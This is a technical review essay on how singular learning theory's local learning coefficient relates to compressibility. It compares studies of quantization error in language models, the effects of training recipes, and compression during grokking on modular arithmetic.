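The trace of the Hessian is a possible explanation. In the 160-million-weight network, it stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during the cooldown, much as the quantization error did. Networks trained with higher peak learning rates had smaller traces.

If the loss were exactly quadratic, its Hessian would have the same trace everywhere, so settling closer to the minimum would not change the average increase in loss from rounding. The spike in error therefore suggests that the cooldown moves the weights to a region with higher curvature or changes their range.

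Weight size complicates this account. Quantization moved the weights further in networks trained at higher learning rates, but raised their loss less. In the quadratic calculation, the loss rises by Tr(H)D²/24, where D is the grid step. If normalization cancels the effect of multiplying a layer's weights by s, that scaling multiplies D by s and divides the layer's part of the trace by s², so the rise in loss stays the same. A smaller trace therefore doesn't guarantee better compression, and the curvature of the networks trained at high learning rates must have fallen by more than the change in weight size explains.

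### Training settings and the estimated LLC

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They changed one setting at a time and repeated every run with five seeds.

| Setting | Values | Other settings | Training steps | Change that lowered the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch 512, no momentum | 30,000 | Higher rate |
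| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 | Smaller batch |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Rate 0.05, batch 512 | 20,000 | More momentum |
| L2 penalty on weights | 0 to 0.1 | Rate 0.001, batch 512, no momentum | 50,000 | Stronger penalty |

In the first three experiments, test accuracy rose as the LLC estimate fell. Lau and colleagues repeated the learning-rate and batch-size experiments with momentum of 0.9 and reached similar conclusions.

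Under a common approximation, the strength of SGD's noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the product of the batch size and one minus the momentum. The first three rows then all vary this one quantity, over ranges of 40-fold, 64-fold and 10-fold, so the four rows provide fewer than four independent confirmations.

The batch-size experiment also changes the number of passes through the data. With 50,000 training images, 100,000 steps amount to 32 passes at a batch size of 16 and 2,048 at 1,024. The small-batch networks had noisier training and far fewer passes, and either could have lowered the LLC.

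Most runs reached a training loss close to zero, but the remaining differences in loss can still affect curvature. For a classifier, the total curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs is at most twice the loss. This limit is a hundred times lower at a training loss of 0.0001 than at 0.01, although both look like zero on most plots. A network trained with a higher learning rate may fit the data more confidently after the same number of steps, and this alone could lower its LLC estimate.

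Part of the reported L2 effect may come from violating the estimator's assumption that the weights are at a local minimum of the sampled loss. Lau and colleagues trained with the penalty but ran the sampler on the loss without it. At a minimum of the loss plus α‖w‖², the gradient of the unpenalized loss is −2αw, not zero, so the sampler can move downhill, which lowers the estimate. A stronger penalty makes this slope steeper unless the weights shrink fast enough to compensate.

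Lau and colleagues also compared SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find regions where many nearby weights have low loss. On a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, entropy-SGD gave lower LLC estimates than SGD across 80 repetitions. This is a useful check on the estimator because entropy-SGD minimizes a quantity closely related to the one that defines the LLC, but it is weaker evidence on whether ordinary changes in recipe alter the LLC.

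### Where the two sets of results agree

| Change in recipe | Estimated LLC, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Quantization error, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Lower | Lower |
| Stronger weight decay or L2 penalty | Lower | Lower |
| Smaller batch | Lower | Not varied |
| More momentum | Lower | Not varied |
| Cooldown at the end of training | Not varied | Higher |
| Averaging checkpoints | Not varied | Lower |

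The two changes that both groups tested had effects in the same direction, as we would expect if a lower LLC makes a network more compressible. But this comparison is between different networks trained with different optimizers. The image classifier repeatedly saw the same 50,000 images and fitted nearly all of them, while the language models had much more text than they could memorize.

Higher learning rates also reduced the trace in the language models, so curvature could produce the same agreement without any change in the true LLC, as with the Pythia checkpoints.

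The cooldown would be a more informative test, because the trace rises sharply during it while the amount of data barely changes. With the Pythia sampler settings (nβ = 30, γ = 300), the LLC estimate should rise with the trace. If quantization error rose over the cooldown while a sampler with a much higher nβ and enough steps gave nearly the same estimate before and after, compressibility would be following curvature, not the number of constrained directions.

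### More training data

*Scaling Laws for Precision* trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. For models trained at 16-bit precision, it fitted the rise in loss from quantization to

C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/g),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits per weight, and C, a, b and g are fitted constants. The fit accounts for 97% of the variation. Since a and b are similar, the rise depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight. The exponential in P agrees with the quadratic calculation, in which each extra bit halves the grid step and cuts the rise to a quarter. That corresponds to g = 0.72.

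Extra training data starts to make the quantized model worse sooner at lower precision. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per weight in the study, the damage became noticeable at about 5 bits and dominated below that.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* fitted Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, quantized to 2, 3 and 4 bits. The rise in loss was

0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50).

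Ten times as much data multiplies the rise in loss from quantization by 3.3, and ten times as many weights reduces it by 41%. The study extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights would need about 17 trillion tokens before 4-bit quantization raised its loss by 0.2 nats, though the formula gives about 10 trillion. Both figures are far beyond the 206 billion tokens the fit covers.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, the newest of the three, disputes that data is the cause. It repeated the experiment with cosine schedules of different lengths and again found that quantization error grew with the token budget. With a constant learning rate followed by a cooldown, the error grew more slowly for a model with 70 million weights and did not grow at all for one with 160 million. SmolLM3's error also stayed roughly level over trillions of tokens at a constant learning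 rate. Under the Pythia formula, it would more than triple between one and ten trillion tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* checked its result with a linear schedule on its smallest model, and the growth persisted. But after a brief warmup, that schedule lowers the learning rate throughout the run, so it doesn't test a long constant phase. The 70-million-weight result is also consistent with a real effect of data in small models. The dispute seems to be about how large the data effect is and whether it persists in models with enough capacity.

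The proposed mechanisms are more alike than the conclusions. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* explains its result by how much the weights move between checkpoints. Early in training the weights change a lot, so the network has to tolerate changes of that size, but later they barely move, and rounding pushes them outside the range they recently covered. A lower learning rate also makes the weights move less, so this explanation predicts a spike in error during the cooldown even if the network sees little new data.

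The coding theorem doesn't settle the dispute because its optimal tolerance shrinks as 1/n, so a larger dataset justifies more precise weights even when λ stays the same. The quantization experiments fix the precision, so any extra damage from quantization must come from a change in the weights themselves.

### Larger models

If tokens and weights both grow tenfold, the available results disagree about the rise in loss from quantization.

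| Source | How the rise in loss varies | Effect of ten times more weights and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Precision* | With tokens per weight | Almost none |
| *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* | As D^0.525 / N^0.226 | Doubles |
| Finzi and colleagues (2025) | Measured at about 20 tokens per weight | Falls |

The last row comes from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), which used one checkpoint of each Pythia model from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each checkpoint was taken after training on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. After 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, the gap in loss shrank as the models grew.

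The disagreement is surprising because the second and third rows use the same model family and quantization method. Differences in training stage don't easily explain it. The 70-million-weight Pythia model reaches 20 tokens per weight near step 670, while the 12-billion-weight model reaches it near step 114,000, when its learning rate was much lower. If a lower learning rate makes quantization more harmful, the larger models should have looked worse. A single power law fitted to all sizes, training stages and precisions may fit poorly when models of different sizes are compared at 20 tokens per weight.

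Finzi and colleagues use the quantized model's size to bound the difference between training and test loss. At 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the model takes 0.15 bits, or 0.10 nats, per training token. A typical loss is about 2 nats per token, so nearly all of the two-part code describes the text and not the model. They also argue that the information in the weights grows more slowly than the number of weights, which would explain why each weight needs less precision in a larger model.

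### Total LLC or LLC per weight?

The coding theorem implies that total LLC should predict the size of an ideal code, and the rounding formula implies that LLC per weight should predict the precision of the rounding grid. An invented example shows how far the second prediction holds.

Suppose a single weight needs 256 quantization levels, and we replace it with k weights, each 1/k as large, so that only their sum affects the loss. The loss still constrains one direction, so λ stays at ½. In the quadratic calculation, the Hessian trace grows by a factor of k and the range of each weight shrinks by the same factor, so the number of levels needed per weight falls as 1/√k.

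| Number of weights k | λ | LLC per weight | Levels | Bits per weight | Total bits on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 1/2 | 256 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | ½ | 1/8 | 128 | 7 | 28 |
| 16 | ½ | 1/32 | 64 | 6 | 96 |

LLC per weight correctly predicts that the larger network needs fewer bits per weight, but it predicts a fourfold drop in each row, while the actual drop is one bit. Total LLC doesn't change, although the grid's total size grows twelvefold. A different code could store only the sum and still use 8 bits.

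Real models resemble this example only partly. If the additional weights were pure duplicates, the rise in loss at a fixed precision would fall as 1/N, but the fit to Pythia gives N^−0.226. With that exponent, a tenfold larger model needs about 0.4 fewer bits per weight under the quadratic calculation. The volume formula would give a tenth as many bits per weight if the total LLC stayed about the same.

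R²Tr(H), where R is the range of the weights, is probably the better predictor for rounding because it includes both weight size and curvature. It is unknown whether LLC per weight adds anything to it, and LLC estimates may not be comparable across sizes.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of the recipe experiments described here measured both the LLC and the compressed size of the same networks. Urdshals and colleagues did measure both, but they varied training time and model size, not the recipe. A direct test could use the 160-million-weight architecture:

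1. Train about 20 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay, schedules and checkpoint averaging, with several seeds for some recipes.
2. Match their validation losses by changing the token budget. This is a convenient adjustment because, after a cooldown, the budget had little effect on this model's quantization error.
3. Measure the LLC at several values of nβ and γ, along with the trace of the Hessian and the range of the weights.
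4. Measure the total bits each network needs at several loss tolerances, using rounding, factorization and pruning.
5. Check whether the LLC predicts those bits among networks with similar R²Tr(H).

With 20 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to differ from zero at the 5% level, so detecting a weak relation would take more runs. If the LLC predicts size only before we account for R²Tr(H), it is acting as a measure of curvature. If it still predicts size afterward, and the result holds at different sampler settings, degeneracy would be a much more plausible cause. Anyone copying the original recipe would also need to check the length of the cooldown, because the paper gives it both as 1,900 steps and as 10% of the run, which would be 19,000 steps.

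Researchers could also test this without new training by estimating the LLC of public SmolLM3 checkpoints during the constant phase and the cooldown, and of the OLMo 2 networks before and after averaging. If the LLC tracks compressibility, it should stay level through the constant phase, rise during the cooldown, and be lower for each averaged network than for the networks that went into it. A steady rise during the constant phase would instead suggest that the LLC was tracking training time.

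## Networks that memorise first and generalise later

Among the Pythia checkpoints, training time alone could explain why the LLC estimate and compressibility move together. Small networks trained on arithmetic are a harder test, because both measures should eventually come back down. In grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, a network quickly fits its training examples but does little better than chance on new ones. Much later, while training accuracy is still perfect, test accuracy jumps to nearly 100%.

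A typical task is addition modulo a prime p, where the network must return the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by p. A network that memorizes has to store an answer for each training pair. With p = 113 and a fifth of the 12,769 pairs used for training, a plain list of those answers takes about 17,400 bits. A network that generalizes needs only the rule, which a short program can state. The architecture, the data and the training loss are nearly the same before and after the network starts to generalize. If solutions with a lower LLC compress better, and the general rule is the simpler solution, the LLC and the compressed size should fall together.

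### Compressed size during grokking

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, followed compressed size through such runs. They trained transformers with one or two layers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. To compress a network, they search for the smallest file that keeps the loss within a tolerance ε:

1. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and a grid step Δ.
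2. Factorize each weight matrix with an SVD, keeping the largest singular values until they make up a share τ of the total. If the factors would take more numbers than the matrix, leave the matrix alone.
3. Round all the numbers to multiples of Δ.
4. If the loss has changed by less than ε, compress the result with the standard program bzip2 and record the file size.
5. Repeat with new values of τ and Δ, which an optimizer proposes from the earlier results, and keep the smallest size.

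The main plots use a tolerance of 1 nat. For a network with near-zero loss, this lets the geometric mean probability of the correct answer drop to 37%, compared with under 1% for guessing.

In networks trained with regularization, the compressed size rose during memorization and fell as test accuracy improved. Unregularized networks never generalized, and most stayed large. Part of the initial rise comes from the method. If an untrained network's loss is within 1 nat of guessing, rounding every weight to zero meets the method's loss criterion, so the network compresses to almost nothing. The later fall is more informative because the training loss is already low by then.

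The result depends on the compressor. Running bzip2 on the raw weights gives a nearly flat curve, with only a slight dip around the time of generalization. Rounding without factorization gives sizes about twice as large and does not show the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. The main Pythia experiment also rounds to a single grid, so a missing drop there would not prove that a network had failed to become simpler.

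DeMoss and colleagues propose a regularizer that penalizes spectral entropy, which is the entropy of a matrix's singular values when they are divided by their sum and treated as probabilities. The exponential of this entropy is the effective rank, which is close to 1 if one singular value dominates and equals the full rank if all are equal. They combine the penalty with weight decay and add noise to the weights during training, which prevents the network from storing information in the weights' finest digits. Networks trained this way had the lowest effective rank and the shortest two-part code of the methods compared. But the compressor saves space when the effective rank is low, and the penalty directly lowers that rank, so part of this advantage is built in.

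DeMoss and colleagues report files 30 to 40 times smaller than bzip2 alone produces. Judging by its dimensions, their one-layer network has about 230,000 weights, so the best files should take roughly 25 kilobytes. The list of training answers takes about 2 kilobytes. The measured size is therefore a loose upper bound on the length of the learned rule, and they found it too large to give a useful guarantee about test error. The evidence comes from how the compressed size changes during training.

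### Generalization first, compression later

Later studies confirm that grokked networks become simpler but differ on when this happens. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal-sized groups by value, divided the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks, and scored each block by how rarely small random programs output it. The total score dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalize.

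Sorting by rank order removes the effect of shrinking a whole layer's weights by the same factor, as intended, but not the effect of shrinking some rows more than others, which creates visible bands. The score also doesn't include a loss tolerance, so it doesn't measure the size of a network that still works. Skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 of the trained network hardly changed its accuracy, which is better evidence about compression at a stated loss of accuracy.

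*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found that compression started after test accuracy had begun to rise in 45 of 45 runs, and in 28 of 29 seeds in another set. Forcing the weights to have low rank did not make grokking happen sooner. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) found a delay of about 20,000 steps between generalization and the fall in rank, and that the delay depends on how large the weights are allowed to be. A network's rank at the moment of grokking may therefore be higher than its rank later in training.

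These results weaken the idea that a network generalizes *because* it becomes compressible, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that a general solution can be compressed further than a memorized one. They also make any comparison with the LLC depend on timing, because measuring once before the jump and once soon after could miss most of the compression.

### LLC estimates before and after the jump

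Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) made the earliest LLC measurements on modular addition in a hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. They trained single-layer networks on this task, and others on a random commutative operation that can only be memorised. For addition, the LLC estimate grew linearly with the modulus p and was within a factor of two of the theoretical value. For the random operation, the estimate was higher and grew roughly as p². For p up to 25, it matched the number of memorised answers almost exactly, apart from a constant.

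This is the clearest evidence that the estimator can distinguish the two kinds of solution. But the estimates can't be converted directly into bits. If λ equals n, the number of memorized answers, then λ ln n is larger than n ln p, the information in the answers themselves, because n is larger than p. The theory's leading term is evidently a poor guide to code length for such small datasets.

The project compared networks trained on different tasks rather than two stages of one run. However, Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC at checkpoints of the addition networks, which were not at a minimum of the loss. To keep the sampler from drifting towards lower loss, they let it move only at right angles to the initial gradient. They say the transition to generalization shows up in the estimates. A reader objected that the estimate only rises more steeply there, which the falling training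 loss could explain. These networks also generalized early, so there was no long period of pure memorization after which the LLC could fall.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the pairs. In the 168 that grokked, he estimated the LLC once before and once after grokking. He ran SGLD for 500 steps with a step size of 0.003 and a localization strength of 5. With these settings, the earlier convergence formula implies that a weight that doesn't affect the loss reaches over 99.9% of its equilibrium variance. Its standard deviation is then 0.45, which may be too wide a neighborhood for small weights.

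The experiment tested whether the time a network takes to grok is exponential in the change in free energy, nL + λ log n. The fitted line had the slope Lakkapragada expected, but a low R². The signs are hard to follow because he defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one and says it is negative, which would mean that the free energy rose, although the hypothesis is about a decrease. He plots the distribution of LLC jumps but gives no average. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the LLC falls, and two measurements per run can't show when the LLC changes.

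He also describes an unpublished test in which a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower LLC than a linear model that generalized. This doesn't contradict the prediction for grokking, because the LLC is relative to the architecture and the two models had different architectures. It does mean that the LLC can't be used as a universal detector of memorization.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give a formula for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. For modular addition with K hidden neurons, a typical solution has

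λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

provided the network isn't too wide. Each neuron has 3p weights, and the formula subtracts one for the rescaling symmetry between its incoming and outgoing weights. With p = 53 and K = 256, λ is 20,224, which is less than 1% below half the number of weights.

A large drop in λ needs a special solution that uses fewer distinct neurons. Under further conditions, the formula holds with K replaced by the number of distinct neurons, so a network with 64 distinct neurons out of 256 would have a λ of 5,056. Merging duplicate neurons and removing unused ones would cut storage by the same factor, so λ would be about half the number of weights left. Here the LLC and a simple compressor should give closely matching results.

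Cullen and colleagues also estimated the LLC from training data throughout the runs, and report that its curve tracks the start of generalization. They note that the LLC indicates which of two solutions Bayesian learning favors, but the optimizer determines when the network moves between them.

### Same order of degeneracy, different LLC

Networks that have all generalized can still have very different LLC estimates. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) studied one-layer transformers of width 128 trained on addition modulo 113 with seven optimizers and three seeds each. All reached at least 98% validation accuracy.

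A dead direction is one along which the loss starts out flat. Its order is k if moving a distance t along it changes the output in proportion to t^k, which makes the loss rise as t^(2k). When a squared-ReLU hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, increasing both by t changes its output in proportion to t³, so k = 3. Along that single line, the volume exponent is 1/(2k), or 1/6.

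Networks trained with SGD and with AdamW both had order 3, as the activation function implies. But when Shirodkar ran the LLC sampler on the weights of the feedforward block (MLP) alone, the median estimate was 33 times higher for SGD (756) than for AdamW (23). He attributes the difference to SGD, without weight decay, reaching a dense solution rather than a compressed one.

| Optimizer | LLC estimate, MLP | LLC estimate, attention | Curvature-based dimension, MLP |
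|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 756 | 624 | 65 |
| AdamW | 23 | 352 | 20 |
| AdamW, matched settings | 55 | 634 | 12 |
| Muon | 17 | 175 | 9 |
| Muon with weight decay | 27 | 146 | 6 |

The table shows how local the effect is. In the attention block, SGD and AdamW differ by less than a factor of two, and they hardly differ with matched settings. The last column is calculated from an approximation to the curvature of the loss, using the same kind of sum as the quadratic formula for the estimator. Its ranking of the MLP blocks across all seven optimizers is similar to the sampler's (rank correlation 0.82), but its value for SGD is only about three times its value for AdamW.

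The order of one direction does not determine the LLC, which also depends on how many directions are degenerate and how they meet. For example, the earlier two-weight network with output ba²x² and target zero has λ = ¼, but moving both weights together gives an exponent of 1/6. Shirodkar did not compress the networks, so "dense" and "compressed" are interpretations of the geometry. One exception is a network trained with a modified Adam, whose MLP had an estimate of 0.4. A normalization weight had collapsed to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, making the block's input constant, so changes to the block's weights no longer affected the output and those weights need no bits.

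The study also shows that sampler settings calibrated on one network can be unreliable on another. On a separate, deeper network, the calibrated estimate was 117 ± 2. The same settings gave 157 ± 57 on a network with a different activation function, and the chains disagreed with one another. Sampling one MLP block of the first network gave 147, more than the estimate for the whole network, while sampling a single dead unit gave negative values at every setting tried. A block's estimate can't exceed the whole network's for a quadratic loss at equilibrium with identical settings, because freeing more weights can't reduce the sum over curved directions. Estimates for a network and its parts therefore can't be reliably compared.

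### Lining up the curves

The following table lists which measure each experiment tracked and when.

| Source | Arithmetic task | Measure | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMoss and colleagues | Modulo 113 | Compressed file size | Throughout training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Modulo 97 | Pattern score of sorted weights | Throughout training |
| Panickssery and Vaintrob | Addition, small primes | LLC | Checkpoints and end of training |
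| Lakkapragada | Addition modulo 53 | LLC | Once before and once after the jump |
| Cullen and colleagues | Modular addition | LLC | Throughout training |
| Shirodkar | Addition modulo 113 | LLC of each block | After the jump |

None of these experiments reports both a compressed size in bits and an LLC estimate for the same network. The closest match is between the addition networks of DeMoss and colleagues and those of Shirodkar, which have the same modulus, width, number of layers and number of attention heads. But DeMoss and colleagues report a size curve without LLC estimates, and Shirodkar reports LLC estimates only at the end of training, so we can't compare when the two measures change. Compressing the SGD and AdamW networks with the file-size method would test whether the 33-fold difference corresponds to a difference in bits.

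*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a joint measurement. It reports both the LLC and a count of effective features for a network learning arithmetic modulo 53. The count is the number of neurons needed to carry a layer's signals without interference, and it dropped sharply when the network generalized. However, it describes the activity in a layer, not the number of bits needed for the weights.

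### Weight decay and weight norm

Weight decay could lower both measures even without generalization, because shrinking the weights of unneeded neurons leaves less to store and creates flat directions. Comparing regularized with unregularized networks can't separate the two causes, because only the regularized networks generalized. The rise and fall within one run is stronger evidence, since the strength of the regularization didn't change. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* suggests the size of the separate effect. In one set of experiments, effective rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15% to 23% in networks that did not.

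The total size of the weights is a poor substitute for description length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that even tiny weights can carry a lot of information in their later digits. Halving a weight's range saves one bit only if the network still tolerates the same grid step.

Shrinking the weights can raise the LLC estimate without changing the description length. If normalization cancels a layer's overall scale and weight decay halves its weights, the earlier scaling argument gives the same number of bits but four times the curvature. At a fixed localization strength, each direction of low curvature then adds up to four times as much to the LLC estimate. This makes a fall in the estimate more convincing when the weights are shrinking, but the experiments would need to report the norm of each layer alongside it.

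Weight decay didn't have a uniform effect in the optimizer comparison either. Adding it to Muon raised the MLP's LLC estimate from 17 to 27 and lowered the attention estimate from 175 to 146. In a deeper network, it lowered the estimate for the whole model from 77 ± 24 to 42 ± 14, based on one run with weight decay and one without. The SGD networks generalised without weight decay and still had the highest MLP estimate, so learning the rule doesn't by itself lower the estimated LLC.
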